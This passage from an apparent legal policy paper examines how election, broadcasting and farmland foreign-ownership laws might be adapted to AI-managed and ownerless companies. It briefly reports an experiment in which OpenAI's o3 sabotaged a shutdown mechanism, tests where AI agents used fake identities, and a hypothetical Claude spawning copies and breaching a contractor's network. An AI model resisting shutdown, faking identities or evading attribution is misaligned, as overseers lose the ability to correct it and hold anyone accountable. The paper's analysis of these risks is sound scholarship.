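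An ownerless entity's licence application might fail before the condition is applied. The FCC requires applicants to disclose who holds interests in them so that it can determine who controls them, and an entity with no owners would struggle to complete the form. The agency could refuse it a licence without ruling on any question about AI and free speech.

A human-control condition would be easier to defend in broadcasting than elsewhere. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court let the FCC require stations to give airtime to people they had attacked, because there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted to use them. But stations have free speech rights, and in 1984 the Court struck down a federal ban on editorials by public stations that received federal grants. The condition would restrict stations less than that ban did, because a station could broadcast the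 same editorial if a person chose it.

#### What prior approval can catch

Prior approval makes the applicant responsible for gathering evidence. An investor who wants 40 per cent of a broadcaster has to explain who they are, and the sale can't lawfully go ahead until the FCC is satisfied. Skipping this step is itself a violation. In 1991, the FCC proposed a fine because nobody had asked for approval before most of the voting stock in a station's parent was transferred to a trustee owned by a Canadian bank.

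Advance approval works for share sales because a sale is a definite event, with a date, a contract and lawyers on both sides. A station can become AI-managed without any such event. Its owner might at first approve every editorial the software proposes, then stop reading them, and within a few months the AI would be in charge. There would be no clear date on which to apply for approval. A regulator would therefore need to require approval at the start, regular attestations, and a report from the owner when the AI receives authority to publish without human approval.

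The committee that admits companies to Delaware's proposed sandbox could ask about their political activity before admitting them, much as the FCC asks about foreign investors. It would have to be careful about restricting that activity, because companies don't lose their speech rights by asking a state for a charter. The *Red Lion* argument, that the government may regulate broadcasters' speech because frequencies are scarce, wouldn't justify such restrictions, since Delaware can charter as many companies as it likes.

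### Media that need no licence

Section 310 doesn't cover most of the places where an AI-managed company could spend its $200,000. It restricts who can own broadcast stations, but not who can buy advertisements on them. It also doesn't limit foreign ownership of newspapers, websites or streaming services. If the Gulf funds had invested only in CNN and not in CBS, the 25 per cent limit would not have applied, because a cable news channel doesn't need a broadcast licence.

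Broadcasters have complained about this difference. Adelante Media Group, which owned 18 radio stations, told the FCC before the 2013 ruling that it was unfair to limit foreign investment in stations but not in competitors such as Netflix, Google and Twitter. The FCC could answer that Congress wrote the limits for radio licences. That explains the agency's powers, but not why Americans should worry more about foreign owners of radio stations than about foreign owners of online services.

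The scarcity of broadcast frequencies can't justify restricting an AI-managed company that publishes a website, because the website takes no frequency from anyone else. In 1974, five years after *Red Lion*, the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, partly because the internet had no comparable shortage of space.

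A shortage of attention is different from a shortage of broadcast frequencies. Two stations on the same frequency make each other impossible to hear, while a reader can ignore a thousand websites and open another. The argument that attention is now the scarce resource, because AI can produce more messages than people can read, would also let the government license human writers, since they compete for attention too.

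A rule on human control of online platforms would therefore need a justification that doesn't depend on radio. Justice Barrett's doubts in *Moody* about platforms that leave editorial choices to AI are one possible starting point, but no court has adopted them as a reason to require a human editor. The rule would also be harder to enforce. The government can revoke a television station's licence if the station breaks its conditions, but websites aren't licensed, so the government would have to find the company behind a site and take it to court.

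## Limits on foreign ownership of farmland

Restrictions on foreign ownership of farmland regulate property rather than speech, so they avoid most of the First Amendment problems raised by the election and broadcasting rules. Ownership of farmland is also harder to hide than ownership of a website, because land can't be moved and a county office records the deed.

Owning land can still bring political power. Whoever owns most of the farmland in a rural county chooses who rents it, decides whether wind turbines go up on it, and can worry local officials by threatening to leave it idle. An AI-managed company in that position might influence county officials, and perhaps the state senator, without buying any political ads. But states mostly defend limits on foreign buyers as protection for military bases and the food supply, so using similar limits to reduce an AI's local influence would give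 them a new purpose.

### Reporting under the 1978 Act

The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 requires foreign landowners to report their holdings but doesn't stop them from buying. The U.S. Code's *Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure* chapter gives a foreign person who acquires or transfers an interest in agricultural land 90 days to report it to the Secretary of Agriculture. Unlike the FCC, which must approve large foreign stakes in advance, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) learns of a purchase only afterwards.

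*Foreign Investments in U.S. Agricultural Land* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, describes the Act's reporting rules. They cover foreign individuals, companies and governments, as well as American companies in which foreigners hold at least 10 per cent. The rules apply to farms, ranches and timberland of more than ten acres, and to smaller plots that earn over $1,000 a year. Leases of less than ten years are exempt.

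Suppose a Canadian company buys an Ohio farm for $4 million and forgets to report the purchase. Under the penalty rule that FindLaw reproduces, the fine for a late report is 0.1 per cent of the value of the owner's interest for each week of delay, or $4,000 a week in this case. If the company reports a year late, it owes $208,000. The fine reaches the legal maximum of 25 per cent, or $1 million, after 250 weeks, which is nearly five years.

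USDA usually charges far less because it doesn't want to discourage late filers from reporting at all. Most fines are under 1 per cent of the land's value, which for this farm would be less than $40,000.

### State limits on foreign buyers

At least 29 states restrict foreign ownership of land, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*. The restrictions range from caps on the acres a foreigner may hold to bans on buyers connected with named countries. Several states restrict only farmland or land near critical infrastructure, but Texas's law covers every kind of real property, as the National Agricultural Law Center points out.

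#### Florida's 2023 law

Florida's law is strictest towards people whose permanent home, or domicile, is in China. They may not buy any real property in the state unless they are American citizens or lawful permanent residents. Judge Luck (2025), in *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, describes one exception that lets a person with asylum or a non-tourist visa buy one home on up to two acres, if it is more than five miles from any military installation. Florida has about twenty military bases, and its lawyers couldn't tell the court how much of the state lies outside the five-mile zones.

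People who already owned property when the law took effect may keep it, but those domiciled in China must register it with the state. The law also restricts purchases in certain places by people from Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria. Every buyer of Florida property, including Americans, must sign an affidavit that the purchase complies with the law. A person domiciled in China who buys illegally commits a felony, and anyone who knowingly sells to them commits a misdemeanour.

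#### Texas's 2025 law

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 17*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, applies to countries that the Director of National Intelligence has recently identified as security risks. These are currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the governor may add others. The law bars these countries' governments, members of their ruling parties, companies headquartered there and most people who live there from acquiring land in Texas. However, someone lawfully living in the United States may buy a home to live in.

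A company based elsewhere is barred if people or companies on the prohibited list own most of it. That threshold is much higher than the 10 per cent in the federal reporting law. If private Chinese investors owned 30 per cent of an American farming company, the company would have to report its land to USDA but could probably still buy more in Texas.

The penalties are also heavier than the federal ones. If a prohibited company bought a $4 million farm, it would owe the state half the farm's value, or $2 million. The minimum penalty for a company is $250,000. A court would also appoint a receiver, an independent manager, to sell the farm. After paying the state's costs and any loans secured on the land, the receiver would return the rest to the company.

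The legislature justified the law partly by citing foreign political influence. Its findings mention Chinese "influence activities" and Russian efforts to stir up political discord, alongside cyberattacks and stolen intellectual property. The findings include no explanation of how owning farmland would help anyone influence politics.

### From *Terrace v. Thompson* to the Florida ruling

States trace their power to restrict foreign landowners to *Terrace v. Thompson*, a 1923 Supreme Court decision. Washington State barred most noncitizens from owning land unless they had declared in good faith that they intended to become citizens. Federal law at the time allowed only white people and people of African descent to naturalise, so Japanese and Chinese immigrants couldn't make the declaration. The Terraces, a couple who wanted to make a land deal with a Japanese man, challenged the law.

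The Court upheld Washington's law. It said that a state may deny land to foreigners unless a treaty provides otherwise, and that Washington could reasonably rely on Congress's choice of who was eligible for citizenship. The Court upheld a similar California law the same year. Congress then stopped immigration from Asia altogether in 1924, as the Harvard Law Review's *Equal Protection* (2026) recounts.

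Congress removed the last racial barriers to citizenship in 1952. From 1971, the Supreme Court usually applied strict scrutiny to state laws that disadvantaged noncitizens, but it never overruled *Terrace*.

#### The challenge to Florida's law

A real estate firm and four Chinese citizens living in Florida sued over the state's law in May 2023. On 4 November 2025, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, ruled against them by two votes to one.

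The majority decided that none of the plaintiffs could challenge the ban on purchases. Yifan Shen, for example, had lived in Florida since 2019 on a work visa and intended to stay, so her domicile was Florida and the ban did not apply to her. She had also signed the contract for her house in Orlando before the law took effect. *Shen v. Simpson*, a page by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that helped bring the case, says the ruling clarified that the ban did not cover three of the plaintiffs. They then dropped the lawsuit, having in practice won a good part of what they wanted.

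The majority did rule on the registration requirement, and thought the state would probably win. Luck wrote that *Terrace* was binding until the Supreme Court overruled it, however weak its foundations. He reasoned that if a state can bar noncitizens from owning land, it can take the smaller step of making them register it. Even without *Terrace*, he wrote, strict scrutiny would not apply because the law exempts permanent residents. Florida needed only a rational basis for the law, and concern about Chinese land purchases was enough.

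Judge Wilson, who dissented, thought later decisions had left *Terrace* with little authority. He also argued that the case didn't fit Florida's law, because Washington had relied on a distinction Congress made about citizenship, while Florida wrote its own rule about China into the statute. Luck answered that Florida had relied on a federal list of foreign adversaries. That explains where the list of countries came from, but Congress never decided that everyone domiciled in those countries was dangerous.

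#### The challenges in Texas

Texas's law has survived for a similar reason. In *Wang v. Paxton* (Oldham, 2025), the Fifth Circuit considered a challenge by Peng Wang, a Chinese citizen who had lived in Texas for 16 years on a student visa. Texas Public Radio (2025) reports that the court dismissed his case because the law didn't affect him. In a second case, a judge dismissed the claims of two of the three plaintiffs because they did not live in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law.

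Neither appeals court has decided whether a state may ban these purchases. The ban may not cover people already settled in the state, and people who live abroad may have trouble bringing a case. A state law on AI-directed landowners would be easier to challenge, because it would plainly cover an AI-managed company that wanted to buy a particular farm.

### Whether origin stands in for threat

The plaintiffs in Florida said that Chinese domicile was a "fig leaf" for Chinese origin. The charge is serious because Washington's earlier law also named no race. It referred only to people who could not declare an intention to become citizens, and Congress had already decided by race who could.

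The majority rejected the charge for lack of evidence. The plaintiffs had given the trial court no figures showing how closely domicile in China matched Chinese origin, and they produced United Nations statistics only on appeal, which was too late. The lack of evidence was partly a failure of preparation, so the ruling does not prove that people domiciled in China and people of Chinese origin are different groups.

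But the laws differ from those of the 1920s. A Japanese farmer in Washington could not escape the restriction by settling there for life, because he could never become a citizen. Under the majority's reading, Florida's ban on purchases does not apply to a Chinese engineer who settles in the state indefinitely. The legislature also dropped an early draft that would have required permanent residents to register. These differences make it harder to argue that the law simply targets people for their ancestry.

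They don't show that Florida's law targets the people who pose a threat. A retired teacher in Shanghai who wants a holiday flat in Miami comes under the same ban as a company buying land for Chinese intelligence. The plaintiffs argued that Florida could have limited the law to foreign powers and their agents. Texas has a separate provision for such agents, which applies to citizens of any foreign country, but it also bars most people who live in the listed countries.

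As evidence of danger, Florida cited figures showing that Chinese investors and the Chinese government held nearly 580,000 acres of American agricultural land at the end of 2021. That is about 1.5 per cent of the 40 million acres that USDA then recorded as foreign-held. The recent rise in foreign holdings is poor evidence about farming, because USDA attributes it mostly to long leases by foreign-owned wind companies.

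AI has no ancestry, so nobody could accuse a limit on AI-directed landowners of hiding a racial motive in the same way. But the limit might still restrict an easily described group because of a danger that few of its members pose. An AI manager that rotates crops on 300 acres is no obvious threat to local government, but a human investor who buys half the county might be. If the concern is concentrated local power, a cap on each owner's acreage would address it more directly.

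### What the federal records miss

USDA relies on foreign owners to report themselves, and it rarely punishes those who don't. The figures in GAO's audit begin in 1998, when USDA first stored them electronically:

| Years | Penalties assessed |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 118 |
| 1999–2006 | 292 |
| 2007–2011 | 74 |
| 2012–2014 | 5 |
| 2015–2018 | 0 |
| 2019–2021 | 3 |

USDA blamed the decline in penalties on a lack of staff. Owners may also have become better at reporting, but that can't be the whole explanation. From 2016 to 2021, foreign holdings grew by 40 per cent, and the department issued only three penalties.

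After GAO's auditors suggested comparing the reports with other government records, USDA searched its farm-programme files for landowners in Washington State. It found 135 foreign owners who had probably failed to report, while the state had 1,243 foreign holdings on file. The search could find only people who already dealt with the department, so it may well have missed others.

The reports that do arrive contain errors. USDA double-counted the largest Chinese holding, more than 27,000 acres, because nobody deleted the old record when ownership changed. Its spreadsheet gave no country for 918 of 43,000 holdings, and one entry recorded a purchase in month 13. Officials collected the reports on paper and typed some details into the spreadsheet once a year.

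They also left out much of the ownership data they had collected. A report must name up to three levels of ownership, but the spreadsheet included only the first. If a Cayman Islands investor held 51 per cent of a farm and a Russian owner behind it held 49 per cent, the spreadsheet would show only the Cayman Islands.

Defence officials told the auditors that the data reached them too late to help find risky purchases near military bases. Congress had ordered USDA to build an online filing system and a public database by the end of 2025. USDA estimated that a database including all past reports would cost about $25 million, but its 2024 budget had only $1 million for work under the Act.

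These problems would be worse in a register of AI-directed landowners. The search in Washington State worked because the department already had files on some of the people it was looking for, and there are no comparable files on companies run by AI. The closest substitute might be a state's business registry, which officials could search for companies that name no living person as an owner or manager.

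### A cap on land held by AI-directed entities

A state could not simply add AI to the Florida or Texas law, because both depend on where the buyer lives or which government is behind the buyer. An AI-managed company owned by an Ohio citizen can buy a ranch in Texas like any other American business. Bills that bar AI systems from owning property wouldn't prevent the purchase either, since the company, not the AI, would hold the deed.

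Some states have also barred corporations from farming, whatever their owners' nationality. These bans are a closer model because they depend on what kind of owner holds the land. An AI-managed company's owner is probably no more foreign than any other company's. The objection to such a company is that it may have no person making its decisions, which resembles an objection to corporate landlords more than a fear of spies.

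This model would also avoid a conflict with federal control of foreign affairs. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments, reviews some foreign purchases near military sites, and the president can block them. In December 2024, a federal judge in Arkansas found that this system probably overrode the state's ban on farmland purchases by certain foreign parties. The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about Florida's registration and affidavit rules, which don't prohibit any purchases. A state that limited AI-directed landowners would face this objection only if it singled out foreign ones, or if Congress set up a federal system for reviewing AI-directed landowners.

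The more likely constitutional problem is the Commerce Clause, which courts read as limiting how far a state can favour its own businesses over those of other states. If Ohio barred AI-directed entities from owning farmland but exempted those with an owner living in Ohio, an investor in Indiana would have a strong case against the law. A rule that applied to every AI-directed entity would be safer.

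Even that rule might cause trouble if Ohio defined the entities by their legal form. If Delaware created its Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and no other state did, an Ohio law against AICs would apply only to companies chartered in Delaware. Ohio could avoid this by basing its definition on how entities make decisions, but its officials would then have to find out who or what had decided to buy the land. A ban on corporate farming is much easier to apply, because a deed usually shows whether the buyer is a corporation.

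A cap on acreage would also need a rule about related companies. If a state let each AI-directed entity own 500 acres, an algorithm that controlled 40 companies could hold 20,000 acres without breaking the limit. The state could count the companies' land together if the same AI controlled them all. But if 40 unrelated families each bought the same farm-management software, the state shouldn't combine their farms merely because copies of one program run them. It would have to check whether the companies shared money or instructions.

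In principle, a cap of this kind would be much easier to defend than a limit on political advertisements, because courts generally uphold economic regulation of businesses if it has any rational basis. A legislature might therefore offer to let an AI-managed company own more land if it promised to stay out of elections. That would probably raise the First Amendment problem again, because the company could object to the condition much as the American HIV groups objected to theirs.

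The cap would not stop the $200,000 campaign against the state senator, since the company could run it from a rented office. It would not affect the assisted company, because its officers decide what land to buy. The AI-managed company's owner could avoid the cap by approving each purchase, or by buying the farm personally and letting the AI run it.

### Who would report for an ownerless entity

The Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act of 1978 is written on the assumption that people ultimately own every company. A report lists the company that holds the land, then its owners, then their owners. For an AI-managed company, this would lead to the person who owns it, and USDA could send that person the reporting form and any fine. If the entity had no owner, the report could list only the entity itself.

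The AI could fill in the form itself, but nobody would be accountable for a false statement. Florida's requirement that every buyer sign an affidavit, whatever their nationality, suggests a partial solution. Whenever a company buys land, a state could require a living person to state under oath who decided on the purchase. The ownerless entity would then have to find someone willing to risk a perjury charge on its behalf. It could hire someone, but a lawyer would probably ask to see records before swearing to facts about a client with no owners.

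Florida's penalty for knowingly selling to a prohibited buyer could help too. The farmer selling the land is a person with money and a local reputation to lose, so the risk of prosecution gives them good reason to ask who the buyer is.

Texas may already be able to act against an ownerless entity. Its law lets the governor bar an "other entity" whose land purchases threaten national security. Companies owned or controlled by American citizens or permanent residents are exempt if no prohibited person is involved, so an AI-managed company with an American owner would be protected under that condition. An entity that nobody owns or controls could not claim the exemption. But the legislature was clearly thinking of foreign and criminal groups, and a court might refuse to apply the law to an ownerless entity.

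If the governor's order stood and the entity bought a ranch anyway, the Texas attorney general could bring a case against the land itself, without needing a person to punish. A receiver could then sell the land without the owner's cooperation. This is an advantage over election law, where an entity may have spent all its money before officials act. But the receiver must pay the entity whatever remains after loans and costs, so an entity that lost a $4 million ranch could still have plenty of money for advertisements unless the state also collected its $2 million penalty.

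## What a statute on AI-directed entities would have to specify

A statute restricting political activity by AI-directed entities would have to specify which entities it covers, what they may not do, which person is responsible for them, how officials would find violations, and what the penalty is. Foreign-influence laws supply usable wording for most of this. They help least with detection because they rely on documents such as passports and share registers, which have no equivalent for AI.

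### The covered entity

The ban on foreign election money classifies donors. That approach works poorly for a company where an AI chooses one payment and an officer chooses the next. The FEC's participation rule applies to decisions instead. A drafter could do the same by barring companies from paying for election advertising unless a person has decided to spend the money, chosen the candidate and set the amount. Officials would then not have to decide whether a company was AI-directed in general.

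The law would still have to specify what doesn't count as a person's decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This broad definition suits guidance on how organisations should govern their software, but in an election law it could cover the programs that bid for online advertising space, which the assisted company may use every day.

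A payment can also be made without a human decision when no AI is involved. A company's by-law might require it to give $1,000 to every state candidate whom the local chamber of commerce endorses. Nobody at the company would pick the candidates, and a clerk with a list could make the payments. Banning them would be odd, because the people who wrote the by-law knew how it would work.

One solution would be to treat an instruction as a person's decision if two people who followed it separately would reach the same result. The by-law passes this test. An instruction to oppose legislators who vote to raise business taxes passes only for determining which legislators to oppose, because anyone can read the voting record. If 30 legislators voted that way and the AI spent the whole budget against one of them, the AI made that choice. An instruction to support candidates who are good for the business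 fails the test altogether.

### The covered activity

The obvious source for a ban is the election statute's list of payments, once the drafter has made clear whether it covers state races and ballot measures. But everything on that list involves money, and an AI manager could write to every voter in the senator's district from ordinary email accounts for little more than the cost of the computing. FARA's wording would reach such messages because it covers publicity work however little is spent, but FARA only requires disclosure. A ban that broad might stop a company from publishing an opinion on its own website, and a court would be unlikely to accept that. A legislature would therefore do better to apply any approval rule to a short list of payments and a labelling rule to a longer list of messages.

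### The answerable human

General election law, rather than foreign-influence law, supplies a useful rule. Every federal political committee must have a treasurer, who authorises its spending, and may not raise or spend money while the post is vacant. A state could extend this rule to any company that spends on elections and require the treasurer to be a living person. The owner of an AI-managed company could take the post, but an ownerless entity couldn't spend on elections until it found someone willing to serve.

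Argentina's government has proposed something similar. According to Inc. Russia, its bill would require even an automated company to have a human administrator to oversee its work, and managers who used AI would still have to check the results. The bill was more cautious than President Javier Milei's announcement in June 2026 of a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots could own and run entirely. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be left to hold accountable, since prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that legal status would make such entities easier to monitor, fine or dissolve.

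A statute would also have to specify what the treasurer must swear to. Minnesota's law on foreign-influenced corporations required the chief executive to certify a fact about the company's shareholders, which an executive could at least try to check. A treasurer can honestly swear that she chose to spend $200,000 against the senator, but not that no AI influenced her. A law that required the second oath would punish people for reading something an AI wrote.

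People might hire themselves out as treasurers. A public list would expose anyone who served 1,000 companies for a small fee each, because the same name would appear 1,000 times. An AI might also invent a treasurer. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in its tests had used fake identities. The state would have to check each treasurer against an official document such as a passport, as a bank does when someone opens an account. This would confirm that the treasurer exists, though not who chose the senator.

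### Tying an AI's actions to a person

Honest companies would name a treasurer, but to catch the others, officials would have to trace an advertisement back through the software that bought it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses an imagined case from 2030 to explain why this is difficult.

A man lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, speed up his slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on an OpenAI model, and works with a group of small open-source models and the household's Alexa. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody admits to running the version of Claude recorded in the logs, and the small models no longer exist.

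Arbel and colleagues call the task of linking each AI action to a responsible human "thin" identity. They compare it with the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They argue that people will often try to break the link, because anyone who uses an AI agent risks liability for what it does. Starting a new copy of a model is also millions of times easier than stealing a human identity.

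In an election case, officials might be unable to find out whether an AI directed the company that bought the advertisements. The website that sold them could name the company, but Arbel and colleagues note that many states let people form an LLC without disclosing who owns it, and that federal ownership-reporting rules currently exempt companies created in the United States.

Technical records wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. Blycha and colleagues point out that current systems can show that an AI agent exists and had permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly authorized it. They call this the "legal attribution gap".

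#### A registered company for AI

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp. AIs run it, but identifiable humans must own it, and a change of owner takes effect only when someone records it publicly. Like Delaware's proposed AIC, an A-corp would have limited liability.

Each A-corp has a unique number and a secret digital key. Its AI manager signs the company's actions with this key and can issue weaker keys to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. A bank or supplier checks the signature and doesn't need to know which copy of which model sent the request. If something goes wrong, investigators can follow the signatures back to the company and its owner. The company can't escape responsibility by claiming that one of its AIs exceeded its authority.

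An election law could require a signature from a key that only the treasurer holds before any company pays for political advertising. This would go beyond thin identity, which shows who owns an AI but not whether the owner chose which senator to support. A treasurer could still give the AI her key, but she would then have sworn to something false, and the record might show a signature made while she was asleep.

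Blycha and colleagues propose registering the AI systems themselves, each linked to one or more identified legal persons. Digital contracts attached to each system would be able to check the relevant law whenever the system acted, so in principle they could block an election payment that no person had approved. But companies are also legal persons, so unless the register required every AI to be linked ultimately to a living person, an AI could be registered to a company that another AI managed.

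The main weakness of all these registers is that people with something to hide may not join. LoPucki argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues think the A-corp would help prevent crime, but they accept that governments may eventually have to make it compulsory and enforce this by controlling access to American markets and computing power. In elections, a state could instead ban websites and broadcasters from selling political advertising to a company without a registered treasurer. This would cover the $200,000 campaign but not free posts and emails.

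### Telling one AI from another

Finding the owner isn't always enough, because the owner may not have been able to predict or prevent what the AI did. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to penalise AIs directly, by taking away money and computing power that they need for their goals. They say this requires only that AIs adjust their behaviour when an action is penalised, not that they are conscious.

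Such a penalty has to fall on the right AI. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, then punishing Anna won't change Betty's behaviour. If the twins care only that at least one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both, because either will happily take the blame for the other. Arbel and colleagues call the task of sorting AIs into separate agents with stable goals "thick" identity, and give six reasons why it is hard:

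- One agent can start many copies that work together.
- Models from different companies can work as a team.
- An agent's model, instructions and memory can change until nothing of the original is left.
- Some copies exist only for the length of a small task, while others may last for years.
- A copy can include just the model, or its instructions and memory as well, so it may be unclear which copy continues the original.
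- Nobody can reliably read an AI's goals from its code, and its behaviour may be misleading.

The A-corp is meant to solve this without anyone having to answer the philosophical questions. An AI that manages an A-corp needs the company's money, so it has good reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. On this account, A-corps that choose those AIs badly will waste their money and close, and each one that survives will behave like a single agent that responds to fines.

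This is a prediction about companies that don't exist yet, and it fits political spending poorly. A shop that wastes money goes out of business, but a company whose rich owner pays it to run advertisements doesn't have to earn anything, so it could be badly organised for years without closing.

An election law that held a human treasurer responsible could mostly do without thick identity, but it would still need a way to decide whether a group of companies was really one spender.

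### One budget divided among a thousand companies

AI entities cost almost nothing to create, according to a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank (abstract reprinted in Solum 2026, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*). Zucca is concerned with companies that cause harm and can't pay for it. An owner can divide a business among many entities with hardly any assets, so a capital requirement for each entity loses its effect.

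An owner could avoid election reporting in the same way. Suppose a state requires a report from anyone who spends more than $250 a year on independent expenditures, the threshold federal law sets for federal races. An AI-managed company that spends $200,000 against the senator would have to file. If the owner instead divides the money among 1,000 companies, each spending $200, none reaches the threshold, and the same advertisements run without any reports to the state.

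Registration fees would discourage this somewhat. If each company cost $100 to register, the owner would pay $100,000, half the cost of the advertisements. At $10 each, the owner would pay only $10,000, and could use the companies again in the next election. Arbel and colleagues argue that registration and capital costs would stop AIs from forming a new company for every task. They add that splitting disrupts a business, and give the example of AT&T, which hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But a company that exists only to buy one advertisement has no other business to disrupt.

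Whether capital requirements help depends on how the legislature writes them. If every company had to hold $5,000, 1,000 companies would need $5 million. If the companies spent $200,000 between them and each had to hold 10 per cent of what it spent, the total would be $20,000 however many companies there were.

#### Adding the companies together

Zucca's remedy is to combine the liability of entities under common control. Election law already does this for contribution limits, treating committees that the same company controls as one. Under a similar rule for reporting, the 1,000 companies would count as one spender and have to report $200,000.

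This is easy if one person openly owns all the companies. If the owner has recruited 1,000 friends and strangers to hold them, officials would need bank records showing that the money came from one account. They face the same difficulty with straw donors.

The rule shouldn't apply to 1,000 unconnected shopkeepers who use the same AI, any more than an acreage cap should combine unrelated farms that use the same software. But if the AI decided in every shop to oppose the same senator, she would face $200,000 of advertising because of one model's tendencies. Zucca similarly points out that a single defect in a shared model can cause accidents everywhere at once, and would make developers liable for such defects. An election law could hardly treat opposition to a senator as a defect, but it could require a developer to disclose that it had trained a model to favour one party.

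The story of the twins helps to separate these cases. The law should treat all 1,000 companies as one if fining one of them would make no difference to whoever runs the other 999, as long as the advertisements continued. A shopkeeper would care much more about a fine on her own shop than about one on somebody else's.

A state could also abolish the threshold, but then anyone who bought a yard sign would have to file a report. A less intrusive rule would require large sellers of advertising to report how much they sold against each candidate and which accounts paid. Most small buyers would have nothing to file, and a thousand $200 purchases from related accounts would be visible in one place.

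### The sanction

Fines, revoked licences and forced sales of land do little to a company that has already spent its last dollar on advertisements.

Dissolving the company is a limited remedy. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that corporate persons exist only because a state registers them, and that a state can also provide for their end. But Ohio can't dissolve a company that Delaware created. It can only stop the company from doing business in Ohio. Dissolution also achieves little when replacements are cheap. If an AI runs 1,000 companies, closing one removes only 0.1 per cent of them.

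It is also unclear whether the threat of losing its company would deter an AI. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about what happens to their copies. But an AI whose goal was to defeat the senator might lose nothing it cared about if the state closed its company after the election. A court order to stop the advertisements beforehand would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before anyone has heard it, which American courts very rarely allow.

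The treasurer is easier to deter, because she will still be there after the election. The law could fine a treasurer who signed for a choice she hadn't made, and reserve prison for people who knowingly did so to hide who was spending. The fine should depend on the total spent by all related companies, because otherwise 1,000 treasurers might each face a penalty based on $200.

Holding AI developers financially liable for unlawful political spending would reach people with more money, but it would also give developers a strong reason to make their models refuse all political work. An AI-assisted company would then lose a lawful tool because of what other companies had done.

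### Other approaches

Several existing laws and proposals approach the problem without borrowing from foreign-influence law. Their effects on the three test cases would be roughly as follows:

| Approach | Assisted company | AI-managed company | Ownerless entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny AI legal personhood | None | None | Probably none |
| Bar AI from holding company office | None | A person must hold the title of manager | Has no lawful manager |
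| Require control by a living person | Little | A person must take back some decisions | Can't comply until a person takes charge |
| Withhold election spending from all corporations | Can't spend | Can't spend | Can't spend |
| Treat hubs that coordinate messages as political committees | Must register if it runs a hub | Must register if it runs a hub | Must register if it runs a hub |

#### Denying AI personhood or office

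Idaho passed the first state law against AI personhood in July 2022, and Utah followed in 2024, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Both laws stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising AI, animals, nature or inanimate objects as legal persons (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). Utah's list also includes the weather. Liebman describes the laws as a backlash against campaigns to extend legal status to such things.

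These laws wouldn't affect the advertisements against the senator, because the buyer is a company. House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in Ohio in 2025, goes further. As introduced, it would stop AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Missouri legislators have proposed similar rules.

A ban on AI managers comes closer to the problem, but it has the same weakness as any test of formal authority. An owner could evade it by taking the title of manager while the AI kept making the decisions. The ban might also have little effect on companies chartered in other states. Courts usually let the state that chartered a company decide who may manage it, so a Delaware AIC could argue that Ohio's rule didn't apply to its manager.

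#### Hoel and Aguirre's proposal

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, report that at least four states now prohibit AI personhood, but they consider this position unstable. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Much of their paper concerns consciousness. They argue that current AI systems are probably not conscious and that, even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to justify giving them human rights.

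Corporations have gained many of the rights of people over several centuries, and Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, warns that an AI running a company would inherit them all. He gives the example of election spending, such as donations to super PACs. He fears that AIs would use any rights they had to obtain more, and he points out that AIs, unlike people, can copy themselves.

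Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons, meaning living humans, control AI systems. They also want AIs to be registered and their decisions to be readable by humans in court, so that nobody can use an AI to avoid liability. These measures would make it much easier to identify an accountable human.

But "control" is ambiguous here, as it is in broadcasting, where a station's owners can claim to control an AI because they could dismiss it. A readable record also helps only if it is accurate, and the explanation an AI gives for opposing the senator may not be the real cause of its choice. The fear that AIs will demand ever more rights is a reason not to give them any, but the owner of an AI-managed company could reply that the rights in question belong to the owner.

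#### Withholding the power to spend

Campaigners in Montana and legislators in Hawaii have proposed denying all corporations the power to spend money on elections, an idea the Center for American Progress supports. A corporation has only the powers that state law gives it, so the state would not grant this one. Supporters argue that *Citizens United* protects a corporation's right to use a power it already has but doesn't oblige a state to grant that power.

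Under this approach, officials wouldn't need to know whether a person or an AI chose the senator, because the company couldn't buy the advertisements either way. But the approach would also silence the assisted company, along with every other corporation. In *Citizens United*, the Court also said that a state can't make companies give up free speech in exchange for the advantages of incorporation. A judge might well decide that leaving out the power forces the same exchange.

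A narrower version would apply only to new legal forms. Delaware's legislature could add a sentence to its draft excluding election spending from an AIC's powers. Existing companies would be unaffected, and an owner who wanted to run political advertisements could form an ordinary company instead. That option would make the rule easier to defend but also easy to avoid, because the ordinary company could informally let an AI make its decisions.

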